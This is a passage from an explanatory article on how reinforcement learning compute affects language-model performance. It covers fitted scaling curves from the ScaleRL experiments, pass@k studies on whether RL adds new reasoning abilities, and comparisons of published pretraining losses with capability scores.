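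Here f is the curve fitted to the model's results below N and extended past it, and p is the fraction of the earlier rate of improvement that remains past N. For example, a model might score 40% at N after gaining 30 points per tenfold increase in thinking, as on the o1 inference panel. Ten times more thinking would then bring it to 40% if p is 0, 55% if p is 0.5, and 70% if p is 1. In many cases, Tillman expects the gains to have no firm ceiling, or to continue until thinking reaches 1,000 to 1,000,000 times N.

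This could make RL cheaper than it would be if training attempts had to be as long as the longest tasks people want done. Training on a million-token attempt costs about ten times as much as training on a 100,000-token one. A developer whose models extrapolate well could train on the shorter attempts and let users pay for longer ones only when a task is worth the expense.

The o1 chart is also harder to apply to later models if RL teaches them to keep making progress on very long tasks. Such training may barely raise a model's score at ordinary lengths, so a training curve like OpenAI's would hardly show the benefit. Tillman expects this training to work best in fields such as maths and cybersecurity, where a model can recognize partial progress, and to spread as models get better at judging their own work elsewhere. Outsiders cannot easily check this because developers don't publish how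 much compute their models used per task in training. Where Tillman is right, Ord's expectation that future gains will come with higher inference bills still holds, but the length of training attempts no longer limits how much inference a user can usefully buy.

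## Controlled experiments on RL compute and performance

OpenAI left the compute figures off its o1 and o3 charts, so outsiders cannot repeat the measurement. Several research groups have since run experiments that vary RL compute and have published the amounts they used. Their runs are far smaller than a frontier developer's, but they show more clearly how performance changes with RL compute and what affects that relationship.

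### The ScaleRL experiments

Khatri and colleagues, a group from Meta and several universities, used more than 400,000 GPU-hours (one GPU-hour is one chip running for an hour). Most of their runs trained a model with 8 billion parameters on Polaris-53K, a set of about 53,000 maths problems. In the standard set-up, each update used 48 problems with 16 attempts at each. The researchers kept 1,000 problems out of training and measured the model's pass rate on them every 100 updates. Longer runs used the same training set, so more compute meant more passes over the same problems.

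The researchers first compared design choices in runs of about 4,000 GPU-hours. They combined the best ones into a recipe called ScaleRL, then reversed one choice at a time in runs of 16,000 GPU-hours. Finally, they trained the 8-billion-parameter model for 100,000 GPU-hours and Llama 4 Scout, a larger model, for about 50,000. Another run mixed maths with code.

R1-Zero's RL stage also took about 100,000 GPU-hours, on older chips. xAI's cluster of 200,000 GPUs provides that many in half an hour. Some chips do more computation per hour than others, but the difference is too small to close this gap.

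### The fitted curve

Khatri and colleagues describe each run with an S-shaped curve:

R(C) = R0 + (A − R0) / (1 + (Cmid / C)^B)

R(C) is the pass rate after C GPU-hours of RL, and R0 is the pass rate at the start. A is the ceiling, which the curve approaches but never reaches, so A − R0 is the most that RL can add. Cmid is the amount of compute at which the model has made half of that gain. B sets how quickly the pass rate rises. Reaching 90% of the gain takes 81 times as much compute as reaching 10% if B is 1, and 9 times as much if B is 2.

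Suppose R0 is 0.20, A is 0.60, B is 1 and Cmid is 10,000 GPU-hours. At 10,000 hours, Cmid / C is 1, so the model has gained 0.20, half of the possible 0.40, and scores 0.40. At 100,000 hours, the gain is 0.40 / 1.1 and the score is about 0.56. At 1,000,000 hours, the gain is 0.40 / 1.01 and the score is just under 0.60. The first tenfold increase in compute therefore adds about 0.16 to the score, and the second adds about 0.03.

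Near its middle, this curve looks log-linear. Doubling compute from 5,000 to 10,000 hours adds 6.7 points, and doubling it again to 20,000 adds another 6.7. But a curve with a much higher ceiling can look almost the same over that range. The second curve below has a ceiling of 1.00, a B of 0.67 and a Cmid of about 52,000 hours:

| GPU-hours | Score if the ceiling is 0.60 | Score if the ceiling is 1.00 |
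|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.24 | 0.25 |
| 5,000 | 0.33 | 0.34 |
| 10,000 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| 20,000 | 0.47 | 0.48 |
| 100,000 | 0.56 | 0.69 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.60 | 0.90 |

The two curves stay within two points of each other from 1,000 to 20,000 hours, so a developer who stopped at 20,000 hours could not tell whether the model had made two-thirds of its possible gain or about a third. The log-linear gains that OpenAI and Amodei report could therefore come from either an early or a late stage of RL scaling.

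### How well part of a run predicts the rest

To test the formula, Khatri and colleagues fitted it to the first 50,000 hours of their longest run and predicted the next 50,000. The model's later scores closely matched the prediction. The method also worked for Scout, where they used the first 16,000 hours to predict scores up to 45,000 hours, and for the 16,000-hour runs, where they used the first half to predict the second. When they ran ScaleRL three times with the same settings, the estimated ceiling varied by no more than 0.015 in either direction.

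These predictions were easier than they sound. According to the fitted values, the longest run had made 93% of its possible gain by 50,000 hours and 98% by 100,000. A standard 16,000-hour run went from 90% to 97% in its second half. The tests show that researchers can predict the last part of a run once its curve has begun to flatten, but they don't show that researchers can estimate the ceiling before then.

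Until a run flattens, the estimated ceiling also depends heavily on the formula. Khatri and colleagues fitted a power law, the type of curve researchers normally use for pretraining, to the longest run. With data from 1,500 to 50,000 hours, the estimated ceiling was 1.0, a perfect score. Without the data from before 5,000 hours, it fell to 0.74. The S-shaped curve gave 0.645 both times, close to where the run levelled off.

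### What raises the ceiling

The fitted values for some of the larger runs show how much the ceiling can move:

| Run | Ceiling A | B | Cmid (GPU-hours) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard ScaleRL: 768 attempts per update, about 14,000 tokens each | 0.610 | 1.92 | 2,542 |
| 512 attempts per update | 0.605 | 1.77 | 2,818 |
| 2,048 attempts per update | 0.645 | 1.70 | 10,909 |
| Attempts of up to about 32,000 tokens | 0.645 | 1.89 | 11,272 |
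| Llama 4 Scout instead of the 8-billion-parameter model | 0.710 | 1.65 | 4,242 |

Larger batches and longer attempts both raised the ceiling by 3.5 points, but the model needed more than four times as much compute to get halfway to that ceiling. A developer who compared only short runs would have rejected both changes. The larger model, Scout, made the biggest difference, passing the smaller model's best score with a sixth of the RL compute.

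Changing the loss function and using higher numerical precision also raised the ceiling in the early tests. The loss function is the formula that turns rewards into changes to the model. Two newer ones, CISPO and GSPO, did much better than DAPO, a variant of GRPO. Precision mattered because the chips that generate the attempts and the chips that update the model run different software, so they calculate slightly different probabilities for the same token. Using more precise numbers in the model's final layer reduced this mismatch and raised the ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61.

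Other choices mainly affected efficiency, which B and Cmid describe. PipelineRL, for example, sends each update to the chips generating attempts as soon as it is ready, even mid-attempt. This leaves fewer chips idle, so the model approaches its ceiling sooner. How the loss was averaged over attempts and how the advantages were scaled also had little effect on the ceiling.

Whether a design choice affects the ceiling or efficiency can depend on the rest of the recipe, however. When Khatri and colleagues reversed one choice at a time in the finished recipe, most versions reached about the same ceiling. For instance, returning to DAPO's loss function mainly lowered B from 2.01 to 1.77. The extra precision made little difference to the 8-billion-parameter model once the other improvements were in place, though it still helped Scout.

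Khatri and colleagues warn in their slides for the 2026 ICLR machine learning conference that longer training cannot fix a recipe with a low performance ceiling. That supports the skeptics' claim that RL runs hit real limits. But ordinary engineering moved those limits by several points, so a plateau may reflect the recipe more than RL itself.

### The comparison with GRPO

Khatri and colleagues also compared ScaleRL with four published recipes, including GRPO as DeepSeek used it. ScaleRL reached the highest ceiling and had the steeper slope that Epoch AI cites in its reply to Ord.

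Part of the gap between ScaleRL and GRPO comes from stability. The GRPO run became unstable after about 6,000 GPU-hours because the length limit cut off too many of the model's answers. In these experiments, training usually broke down once 10–15% of answers were cut off. In ScaleRL runs on the same model, the share stayed below 5% for most of training.

The comparison is limited as evidence that RL curves have become steeper since o1 and o3, because nobody outside OpenAI knows whether the company was using anything like GRPO at the time. *How to scale RL*, an Interconnects newsletter article about the study, mentions that some employees of frontier developers had described GRPO as far behind their own methods, but says this is true only of the unmodified version. If OpenAI's method was already better than GRPO in 2024, it had less room to improve than the comparison implies.

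Interconnects also criticizes the choice of problems because, in its experience, an 8-billion-parameter model can learn to solve most problems of this kind just by imitating worked solutions. The study did not test how the curve changes with harder data, or how a developer should choose a base model for RL. Researchers studied both questions in 2026.

### Straight lines and plateaus in later studies

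In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested whether scores during RL follow a straight line or an S-shaped curve. They trained two copies of a 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 base model, one on 48,000 maths problems and the other on the same problems plus 5,000 coding problems. Over the first 200 updates, the line and the curve both fitted the scores almost perfectly and were often nearly indistinguishable.

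The researchers then continued to 350 updates, nearly doubling the compute. The model trained only on maths stayed closer to the straight line, while the one trained on maths and code began to level off. Adding a fairly small set of coding problems therefore changed which formula predicted better. Predictions were more reliable for maths tests than for coding and planning, so a smooth curve in one field is weak evidence about another.

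Another paper, *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws* (Zheng, Lyle and colleagues, 2026), found no plateau even with much more compute. The agents, trained at Google DeepMind to play games, were small neural networks rather than language models. The researchers rated them with Elo, the chess rating system. Two agents played the same set of game levels separately, and the agent with the higher score on each level counted as the winner of that level.

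In both games, Starpilot and Craftax, each tenfold increase in compute added about 220 to 240 Elo points. On the usual Elo scale, the agent with ten times the compute would win nearly 80% of the time. The trend also correctly predicted the performance of agents trained with up to 100 times more compute, but the average game score could not be predicted this way.

Elo has no maximum, whereas a pass rate must flatten before it reaches 100%, so some plateaus in language-model studies may come from the test. This cannot explain all of them, since ScaleRL's ceiling of 0.61 leaves many problems unsolved. Zheng and colleagues also caution that not every RL environment will have a scaling law. In their Craftax experiments, the best network size did not always grow with compute.

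### Running out of useful problems

A model can also stop improving on new problems because it has learned what it can from its training problems. In *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026), a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 maths model went through the same training set 20 times. During the first five passes, it improved on the training problems and new ones. After that, its success rate on the training problems rose from 69% to 77%, while its score on new problems stayed at around 72%.

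New problems can restart progress when a model stops improving under RL. *Golden Goose* (2026) began with a 1.5-billion-parameter model that had plateaued after more than 20,000 GPU-hours of RL on 136,000 varied tasks. Another 1,100 GPU-hours on the same tasks brought only marginal gains. Training on new tasks made from internet text improved the model further, especially in science, where the original set had few problems. This shows that the plateau came from the original set of tasks rather than from a limit of the model or of RL.

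This may explain why OpenAI's curve rises over a much wider range of compute than ScaleRL's. With a B of 1.92, a standard ScaleRL run goes from 10% to 90% of its gain over about a tenfold range of compute. OpenAI's AIME scores rose from 26% to 88% over a 10,000-fold range, which corresponds to a B of about 0.33 on a curve that runs from 0 to 1. OpenAI probably did not keep the problems, methods and model fixed. If so, its chart is closer to a series of overlapping curves, each starting before the last one flattened.

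### More attempts at each problem

Developers can also spend extra compute on more attempts at each problem. Cheng, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *IsoCompute Playbook*, studied this with about 120,000 GPU-hours and three models of 4 to 8 billion parameters. They divided the total number of attempts into three parts:

total attempts = problems per update × attempts per problem × number of updates

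With a small compute budget, a few attempts per problem worked best because they left room for more updates to the model. But those runs levelled off early, and runs with more attempts per problem eventually overtook them. On a set of 6,000 fairly easy problems, the best number of attempts per problem rose to 512 as the budget grew, and raising it as high as 2,048 did not help. On hard problems, the best number stopped rising sooner, because the model learns nothing from extra attempts at a problem it never solves.

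Cheng, Xie and colleagues think more attempts per problem help because problems interfere with one another. An update that improves the model on one problem can make it worse on another, and by the end of training the model almost always failed some easy problems. Sampling each problem more often spreads the improvement more evenly.

The best number of attempts per problem also depended on the size of the problem set. With only 500 problems, 256 attempts worked best, and 512 led to overfitting and lower scores on new problems. Khatri and colleagues had found almost no difference between 8 and 32 attempts per problem when they kept the total per update the same, but they compared a much narrower range. A run that plateaus with eight attempts per problem may keep improving with 64 if there are enough problems.

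### How pretraining changes the return on RL

Interconnects had asked for research on which base model to choose. Shen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, studied this question using chess because pretraining many language models on ordinary text would have been too expensive. They pretrained models of 5 million to 1 billion parameters on human games, taught them to write out possible continuations before choosing a move, and then used RL on chess puzzles. They tested 36 combinations of pretraining and RL.

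Models with a lower pretraining loss scored higher after the same amount of RL. They also improved faster, and the slope of the RL curve rose by about the same amount with each doubling of the pretraining data. The same pattern held for a 1-billion-parameter language model pretrained on 10 billion to 200 billion tokens of mathematical text.

If this holds at the frontier, RL scaling has no single slope. The slope Ord measured on o1 and o3 would apply only to the base models OpenAI had at the time, and OpenAI's improved pretraining during 2026 should have made later curves steeper. Gains would also be harder to credit to one stage, since better pretraining raises the return on RL. But the largest model in the study had only 1 billion parameters, so applying the result to frontier models is a long extrapolation.

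The best split of compute between pretraining and RL also changed with the total budget. For the model with 20 million parameters, the best share for RL rose from 5% to 32% as the budget grew. At small budgets, more pretraining helped more than extra RL, but it had diminishing returns. These percentages are for chess and don't show the best share for frontier models.

Shen and colleagues fitted straight lines instead of estimating a ceiling. Most of their runs ended while scores were still rising, and they considered a ceiling estimated from such runs unreliable.

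The benefit of a larger model can depend on how the reward is calculated. In *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning for Long-Horizon Tool-Using Agents* (2026), researchers trained models to plan trips with software tools. Moving from 3 billion to 7 billion parameters raised the success rate by 15.8 points with one reward calculation, but by only 7.1 points with another.

### Agent tasks and the number of environments

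Most of these studies used maths or code, but developers now also want models to carry out long tasks with websites and other software. In *How Data Scales in Agentic Reinforcement Learning*, He, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied which kind of additional training data helps most with such tasks. They trained models of 4 to 14 billion parameters on software repair, web browsing, app use, and maths with a code interpreter.

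The researchers varied the number of environments, the number of tasks and the number of attempts at each task separately. For each one, they fitted a power law:

loss = K × D^(−α) + minimum loss

The loss is the negative logarithm of the success rate, so it falls as the model succeeds more often. D is the quantity being varied, K is a constant, and a larger α means the loss falls faster as D grows. On maths and code with an 8-billion-parameter model, α was 0.41 for environments, 0.26 for tasks and 0.11 for attempts. Doubling the number of environments therefore removes about 25% of the loss above the minimum, compared with 16% for tasks and 7% for attempts.

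The order was the same in all 21 tested combinations of model, training algorithm and field. With few environments, adding tasks brought almost no improvement. In one comparison, two runs with the same number of tokens and the same compute ended 14 percentage points apart because their data was divided differently, which a chart of total compute alone would not show.

Entirely new environments helped more than variations on existing ones. In the maths and code experiments, every environment was a variation on the same Python tool, but in other fields He and colleagues compared variations with entirely new apps, websites or code repositories. The new environments had an α of 0.44, against 0.28 for the variations. Rewarding partial progress had the same effect as making 1.4 to 2.1 times as many attempts, but did not change the value of extra environments or tasks.

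This is close to the experiment that could test Amodei's comparison between RL and GPT-2. For software repair and apps, the researchers tested the models on repositories and apps left out of training, and performance improved as the training environments became more varied. That supports Amodei's view that variety produces more general skill. But the software pool contained only 128 environments from 11 repositories, and the tests involved the same broad kind of work as the training. The results do not show whether a model trained on software and websites would get better at something like negotiating a contract.

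A larger study at Apple supports the same conclusion, though it did not use RL. Szot, Abnar and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Tool-Use Agents via Controllable Environment Synthesis*, generated 458,752 tasks across 64 artificial apps and trained 849 models on different selections of those tasks. As the amount of data grew, adding new tools and databases became more useful than adding tasks for the existing tools. A formula that included the variety of tools and databases predicted results for runs with up to 16 times more compute with an average error of about 0.03 on a normalized score, compared with about 0.17 for a formula that counted only tasks.

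Szot and colleagues trained their models to imitate successful attempts by a stronger model because RL for every setting would have taken too much compute. Their results are therefore better evidence about which environments to build than about how much a model would improve from RL in them.

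## Experiments on whether RL adds new abilities

Some skeptics hold that RL mostly makes a base model's existing abilities more reliable. If so, the base model's abilities limit what RL can achieve, and further progress has to come from pretraining. Researchers have tested this claim since 2025, mostly with pass@k.

### How pass@k works

If a model solves a problem with probability p on each attempt, its chance of solving it at least once in k attempts is:

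pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

A model that solves a problem in 1% of its attempts has a pass@1 of 1% and a pass@250 of about 92%. If RL raises its success rate per attempt to 50%, pass@1 becomes 50 times higher, but pass@250 only rises to nearly 100%, because the model could already solve the problem in most sets of 250 attempts.

RL can also reduce the range of problems a model can solve given many attempts. Suppose a base model solves each of two problems 1% of the time, and RL raises its success rate to 50% on one and lowers it to zero on the other. Average pass@1 rises from 1% to 25%, but average pass@250 falls from 92% to 50%, so the two models' curves cross when pass@k is plotted against k.

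No number of attempts k marks an absolute boundary on what a model can solve, because a language model gives almost any text some tiny probability. A model that solves a problem once in 10,000 attempts will usually fail every attempt at k = 256. In these experiments, a "new" ability is therefore one that RL makes likely to appear within a fixed number of attempts. This also matters for training, because a run with 16 attempts per problem would almost never solve a problem with a one-in-10,000 success rate.

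### Base models overtake RL-trained ones

*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, April 2025) compared Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 models, mostly with 7 to 32 billion parameters, before and after RL. The models were tested on maths, programming and visual reasoning, with up to 1,024 attempts per problem. The RL-trained models did better with one attempt, but the original models caught up within tens or hundreds of attempts and then overtook them. On Minerva, a set of maths and physics problems, the 32-billion-parameter base model led by about 9 points with 128 attempts. On the 30 problems of the 2024 AIME, a 7-billion-parameter model solved 19 after RL, and its base model solved those 19 and four more.

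Yue and colleagues also trained a 7-billion-parameter model on 2,000 competition problems and tested it on 821 others:

| Training steps | pass@1, training problems | pass@1, new problems | pass@256, new problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9% | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 26.1% | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 33.6% | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 42.5% | 28.3% | 63.9% |

Each step used 128 problems, so by the end the model had gone through the training set about 29 times. The first 150 steps brought most of the improvement on new problems and reduced reach by less than a point. After that, the model mainly got better at the problems it was training on. Much of the narrowing therefore seems to come from training too long on a small set, which an RL run can avoid. But reach did not grow at any checkpoint.

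Even if the base model's existing abilities set a firm limit on RL, RL can still have a lot of room to improve a model's scores. After 450 steps, the model in this run solved 28% of new problems on the first attempt, while the base model could solve 69% in 256 attempts. The gap stayed above 40 points for all six RL algorithms in the comparison.

By contrast, a model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, meaning it was trained on R1's solutions, did better than its base model at every k, so the test can detect added abilities. Yue and colleagues suggested that RL stays within the base model's range because attempts that differ greatly from the model's usual outputs are usually nonsense and earn no reward. They limited their conclusion to current methods and thought that larger-scale training, or training agents through repeated interaction with an environment, might do better.

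### Lucky guesses

Every AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses would include the right one about 64% of the time. A base model could therefore score well at large k without being able to solve the problems. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (Wen, Liu and colleagues, 2025) counted an attempt as successful only if its chain of thought was correct too. A smaller reasoning model judged each chain several times, and the researchers checked some of its verdicts by hand.

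By this stricter measure, RL improved a 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model's results on the 2024 and 2025 AIME at every k up to 1,024. The difference was less clear on two easier sets, where the base model could already find correct solutions within a few attempts. RL brought no improvement on Minerva.

Wen and colleagues also prove, under simplifying assumptions, that GRPO makes sound reasoning more common as long as sound reasoning leads to the right answer more often than flawed reasoning does. But the proof starts from a model that already produces some sound reasoning, so it does not show that RL can create sound reasoning in a model that had none.

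Guessing explains only part of the original finding. Yue and colleagues found the same crossing curves in programming, where a model is unlikely to pass a full set of tests by luck. They also read the base model's correct answers to the hardest AIME problems it solved. After excluding one unclear case, they found at least one valid chain of thought for five of the remaining six problems.

### Longer training on more varied tasks

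Early RL experiments may have been too short and too narrow for a model to find anything new. NVIDIA's ProRL project (2025) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model for thousands of steps on maths, code, science, instruction following and logic puzzles. According to *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training* (2026), the project's researchers argued that prolonged RL let the model solve some problems that the base model had failed to solve even with extensive sampling. Wen and colleagues note that the researchers also acknowledged some reduction in the range of problems the model could solve, as measured by pass@k.

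Performance levelled off after about 3,000 steps. A follow-up from NVIDIA, *BroRL* (Liu, Lu and colleagues, 2025), restarted progress by raising the number of attempts per problem from 16 to 512. When a correct solution does not appear among the attempts, an update can make it less likely by raising the probability of other text. A solution with a 1% chance of appearing in each attempt is missing from all 16 attempts 85% of the time, but from all 512 only 0.6% of the time. Earlier studies found that RL reduced the range of problems a model could solve, and training with too few attempts may explain part of that loss.

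A broader comparison in October 2026 found little new reach in models of this kind. Yang (2026), in *What Outcome RL Buys*, tested 20 released RL-trained models, including the second version of ProRL, against the models they started from. Yang divided each gain in pass@1 into three parts:

- finishing, which means answering before the token limit
- reliability, which means being right more often once finished
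- reach, which means solving problems that the starting model finished eight times and got wrong every time, minus the same count in reverse

Reach added at most 2.1 percentage points on any of four physics and maths sets. Yang then checked 144 physics problems that only the RL-trained model had solved, and only about five successes held up. ProRL's gain on physics came entirely from finishing answers within its 8,000-token training limit.

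Raising the token limit often removed the advantage of RL. Yang selected problems on which RL-trained models finished more often and scored higher than their starting models with a limit of 4,000 tokens. On these problems, the RL-trained models scored 68% and the starting models 44%. With a limit of 64,000 tokens, the starting models reached 80%.

All 20 starting models were already reasoning models, and distillation had widened the range of problems they could solve before this RL began. The results are therefore weak evidence about RL applied directly to a base model. *What Broke & Why* reports a much smaller test, with 30 maths problems and up to 64 attempts at each, in which a 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 model also solved more distinct problems before RL than after it.

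### When RL does extend a model's reach

Nobody outside the developers knows exactly what data a commercial base model was pretrained on, so it is hard to prove that an ability is new. Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025), in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, avoided this problem by pretraining their own 100-million-parameter models on artificial word problems that took 2 to 10 arithmetic operations. A program checked every step of a solution as well as the answer, which ruled out lucky guesses.

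In experiments by Zhang and colleagues, RL raised pass@1 but not pass@128 on problems of 2 to 10 operations, the same pattern Yue and colleagues found. But RL on problems of 11 to 14 operations, which the base model could solve occasionally, raised pass@128 by as much as 42%. The improvement carried over to problems of 15 to 20 operations, which the base model almost never solved. RL worked best on tasks that were hard but that the model could sometimes solve, which Zhang and colleagues call its "edge of competence".

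RL also needed some relevant pretraining data. When the researchers set the arithmetic in a different kind of story, RL failed if that kind made up 0.1% or less of the pretraining data. With 1%, the model learned through RL to solve even the 20-operation versions.

Experiments on combining skills support the same conclusion. In *OMEGA* (2025), models that had learned two maths skills separately through RL usually failed on problems that needed both. *Select and Improve* (2026) found that RL extended a model's ability to chain problems together only if the model had first seen some two-part examples in supervised training. *Composition-RL* (2026) trained models on pairs of linked problems and tested them on chains of three. A 4-billion-parameter model scored 69% after this training, compared with 40% after RL on ordinary problems.

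These results help explain how RL can produce something new from skills the model already has. Suppose a task takes 20 independent steps and a model gets each right half the time. It will complete the task about once in a million attempts, too rarely for any practical pass@k test to detect. If RL teaches the model no new steps but raises its success rate on each one to 95%, it will complete the task 36% of the time.

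Studies of individual tokens and steps fit this account. *Sparse but Critical* (2026) found that RL rarely promotes a token to which the base model gave a very low probability. Yang found that nine out of ten new steps that a human reader confirmed in the RL-trained models' solutions also appeared in the starting models' attempts.

If every attempt at a task fails, however, pass-or-fail RL learns nothing from it. In *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) addressed this by giving models of 7 to 8 billion parameters a few worked solutions from a teacher. In each of three rounds, they chose 20 problems that the model solved rarely or not at all in 256 attempts, trained it on solutions to them and then resumed RL. Pass@256 rose by 9.8 points on average over the starting models, whereas ordinary RL lowered it by 0.5. About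 60 examples were enough for RL to make progress, although the solutions in them came from the teacher rather than from RL.

### Larger models and agent tasks

In *Ring-Zero*, Tang, Cao and colleagues (2026) applied RL directly to a trillion-parameter base model, much larger than those in earlier experiments. They describe an early "discovery" phase, in which the model became able to solve a wider range of maths problems, and a longer "sharpening" phase, in which it solved problems in that range more reliably. It also learned from fewer examples and reached a higher performance ceiling than a 104-billion-parameter model. If the two-phase pattern is general, a study that compares only the start and end of a run could miss the early widening.

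Agent tasks are a better test of whether RL adds new abilities, because they take many steps and each step depends on what the agent has found so far. Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, trained a 7-billion-parameter model to answer questions with a search tool. Some questions needed two searches, with the second depending on the result of the first. Given 64 attempts at each of 100 such questions, the model solved 77 before RL and 81 after it. The 81 included five it had not solved before, and it no longer solved one of the original 77.

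The margin is small. If RL made no difference, a split at least as uneven as five to one would still occur about 22% of the time. The evidence that RL beats imitation is stronger. A copy of the model trained to imitate expert searches on the same training questions solved only 73. The RL-trained model solved nine questions that this copy missed and missed only one that the copy solved.

*KARL* (2026) reports a larger effect for a search agent built on the open model GLM 4.5 Air. After three rounds of RL, the agent's best result in two attempts beat the original model's best in 16. But in Yue and colleagues' experiments, the original models sometimes needed hundreds of attempts to catch up, so 16 may be too few to show that the agent gained new abilities.

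RL has produced some of its largest gains on long programming tasks. In *Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks*, Mehta, Ritchie and Chen (2026) used RL to train Kimi K2.7 Code, an open coding model with a trillion parameters, on 1,700 tasks. After training, the model solved five of the 66 hard command-line tasks in Terminal-Bench 4, up from none. On SWE-Marathon, where agents have up to ten hours to build a complete system, it solved five of 20 tasks, up from one. None of the training tasks were as long or as broad as those in SWE-Marathon.

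The original model was often close to succeeding. On DeepSWE, another programming benchmark, half of its failed runs passed at least 86% of the tests for the requested feature. After RL, the model was better at following the whole specification, testing its work and leaving existing features intact. Mehta and colleagues conclude that the model already had most of the domain knowledge and that RL taught it how to finish the work. They gave each model only one attempt per task, so it is unknown how many tasks the original could have solved with 100 attempts. They also work at Surge AI, which supplied the training tasks.

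The reward gives partial credit, so RL can make progress on tasks the model never completes. An attempt that passes 3 of 12 checks receives 0.25, so training can favour it over one that passes none. The reward drops to zero if the model breaks an existing feature.

### What carries over to frontier training

For maths problems with a single answer, the evidence still favours Yue and colleagues' main finding that RL mostly makes existing abilities more reliable. The stronger claim, that RL cannot give a model abilities its base model lacks, no longer holds as a general rule. Zhang and colleagues produced clear counterexamples under controlled conditions. Results for agents also suggest that RL can add abilities, though researchers have rarely tested agents with many attempts per task.

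Most of these studies used models with 32 billion parameters or fewer and modest sets of problems. Their exact figures, such as the value of k at which the curves cross, probably won't apply to frontier models. Models of any size should still need a foothold, since that need follows from how the training works. A frontier developer may have no stronger model to provide worked solutions, so the foothold has to come from pretraining, mid-training, human experts or partial credit.

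The starting point for RL can also change. As a model improves, it can sometimes solve tasks it used to always fail, so Zhang and colleagues recommend retesting the pool of tasks regularly to find them. Partway through their training, Tang and colleagues went back to the original base model, trained it on shortened versions of the RL-trained model's correct solutions, and then continued with RL. A frontier developer can repeat this process and also start again from a better base model, so a limit measured in one run on one set of problems may be well below what several rounds can achieve.

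## What released models show about the contribution of RL

The dispute is about released models, but most controlled experiments use small models. Each released model differs from the one before it in several ways at once, so for years outsiders could not tell whether a higher score came from a better base model or from later training. In late 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic published the pretraining losses of their models, which lets outsiders compare models with equally good base models to see how much their abilities still differ.

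### The two disclosures

Pachocki's essay of 22 November gave the losses of OpenAI's base models from GPT-3.5 onward. OpenAI measured them on a fixed set of held-out text from its own codebase, and Cotra and Denain count 13 models in the data. OpenAI reports the loss as log-perplexity. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains how to calculate it. At each position in the text, one looks up the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next, and then averages:

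log-perplexity = average of −ln(probability of the correct next token)

GPT-4o's value of about 0.904 corresponds to a geometric mean probability of e^−0.904, or about 40%. GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI released in November 2026, has a value of 0.761, corresponding to about 47%.

A company's private code is useful for testing models because no model can have memorized it from the public internet. OpenAI staff quoted in *GPT 4.5*, a set of notes on that model, called the company's internal codebase their best held-out test.

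On 4 December Kaplan published Anthropic's losses in reply. He also compared loss with scores on AECI, Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), for both companies' models. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese summary, points out that each company measures loss on its own code, so only the slopes can be compared directly, not the values. AECI scores are not strictly comparable either, because, according to 机器之心, Anthropic tested Claude models in their best internal configuration and OpenAI's models in their public one.

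| Model | Pretraining loss | AECI |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.761 | 176.4 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | about 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | about 0.279 | 132.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | about 0.279 | 140.5 |

"Claude 3.6 Sonnet" is the informal name for the version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet that Anthropic released in October 2024.

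### Large gains with almost the same loss

The score rose by 22 points from GPT-4o to o3, while the loss fell by only 0.002. For scale, Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) and GPT-5 (August 2025) are 20 points apart on Epoch AI's public index. GPT-4.5 had a better base model than GPT-4o, with a loss 0.028 lower, but scored only 10 points higher. Ranking the models by loss would therefore put GPT-4.5 ahead of o3 despite its lower score, a problem that Kaplan raises, according to 凤凰网科技's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026).

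Epoch AI's public index shows the same result, so Anthropic's scoring is not responsible for it. On that index, GPT-4o scores between 128 and 130, depending on the version, while GPT-4.5 scores 137, o1 scores 142 and o3 scores 147. The uncertainty ranges for o3 and GPT-4.5 do not overlap.

The pattern also continued well after o3. Mowshowitz observes that the loss of OpenAI's models changed little between GPT-4 (March 2023) and GPT-5.2 (December 2025). Over that time, the company's score on the public index rose from 126 to 152. OpenAI's work after pretraining accounts for most of those 26 points, unless the base models improved in some important way that the loss doesn't measure.

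Claude 3.5 and 3.6 Sonnet were not reasoning models, so the 2.9-point gain between them came from other changes after pretraining. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Anthropic's first reasoning model, added another 7.6 points. At most about three-quarters of the total gain therefore came with the introduction of long reasoning.

These comparisons are strong evidence that a model can improve greatly without a better base model. Lorica also credits RL with much of the gain from GPT-4o to o3. This is reasonable if it means RL made long reasoning useful. But o3 writes a long chain of thought before answering and GPT-4o does not, so the 22-point gain includes the benefit of much more inference compute. Separating the effect of RL training from that of inference compute would require o3's score with its reasoning cut to the length of GPT-4o's answers.

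Loss cannot help isolate RL's contribution. OpenAI says that chain-of-thought reasoning does not lower a model's perplexity, according to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). A base model's loss therefore does not show how much the finished model will gain from thinking before it answers, or how much RL has improved that thinking.

Other changes came after pretraining too, including supervised finetuning. Raschka also mentions the harness, the software that runs a model and connects it to tools. Part of o3's lead over o1 may come from its use of tools.

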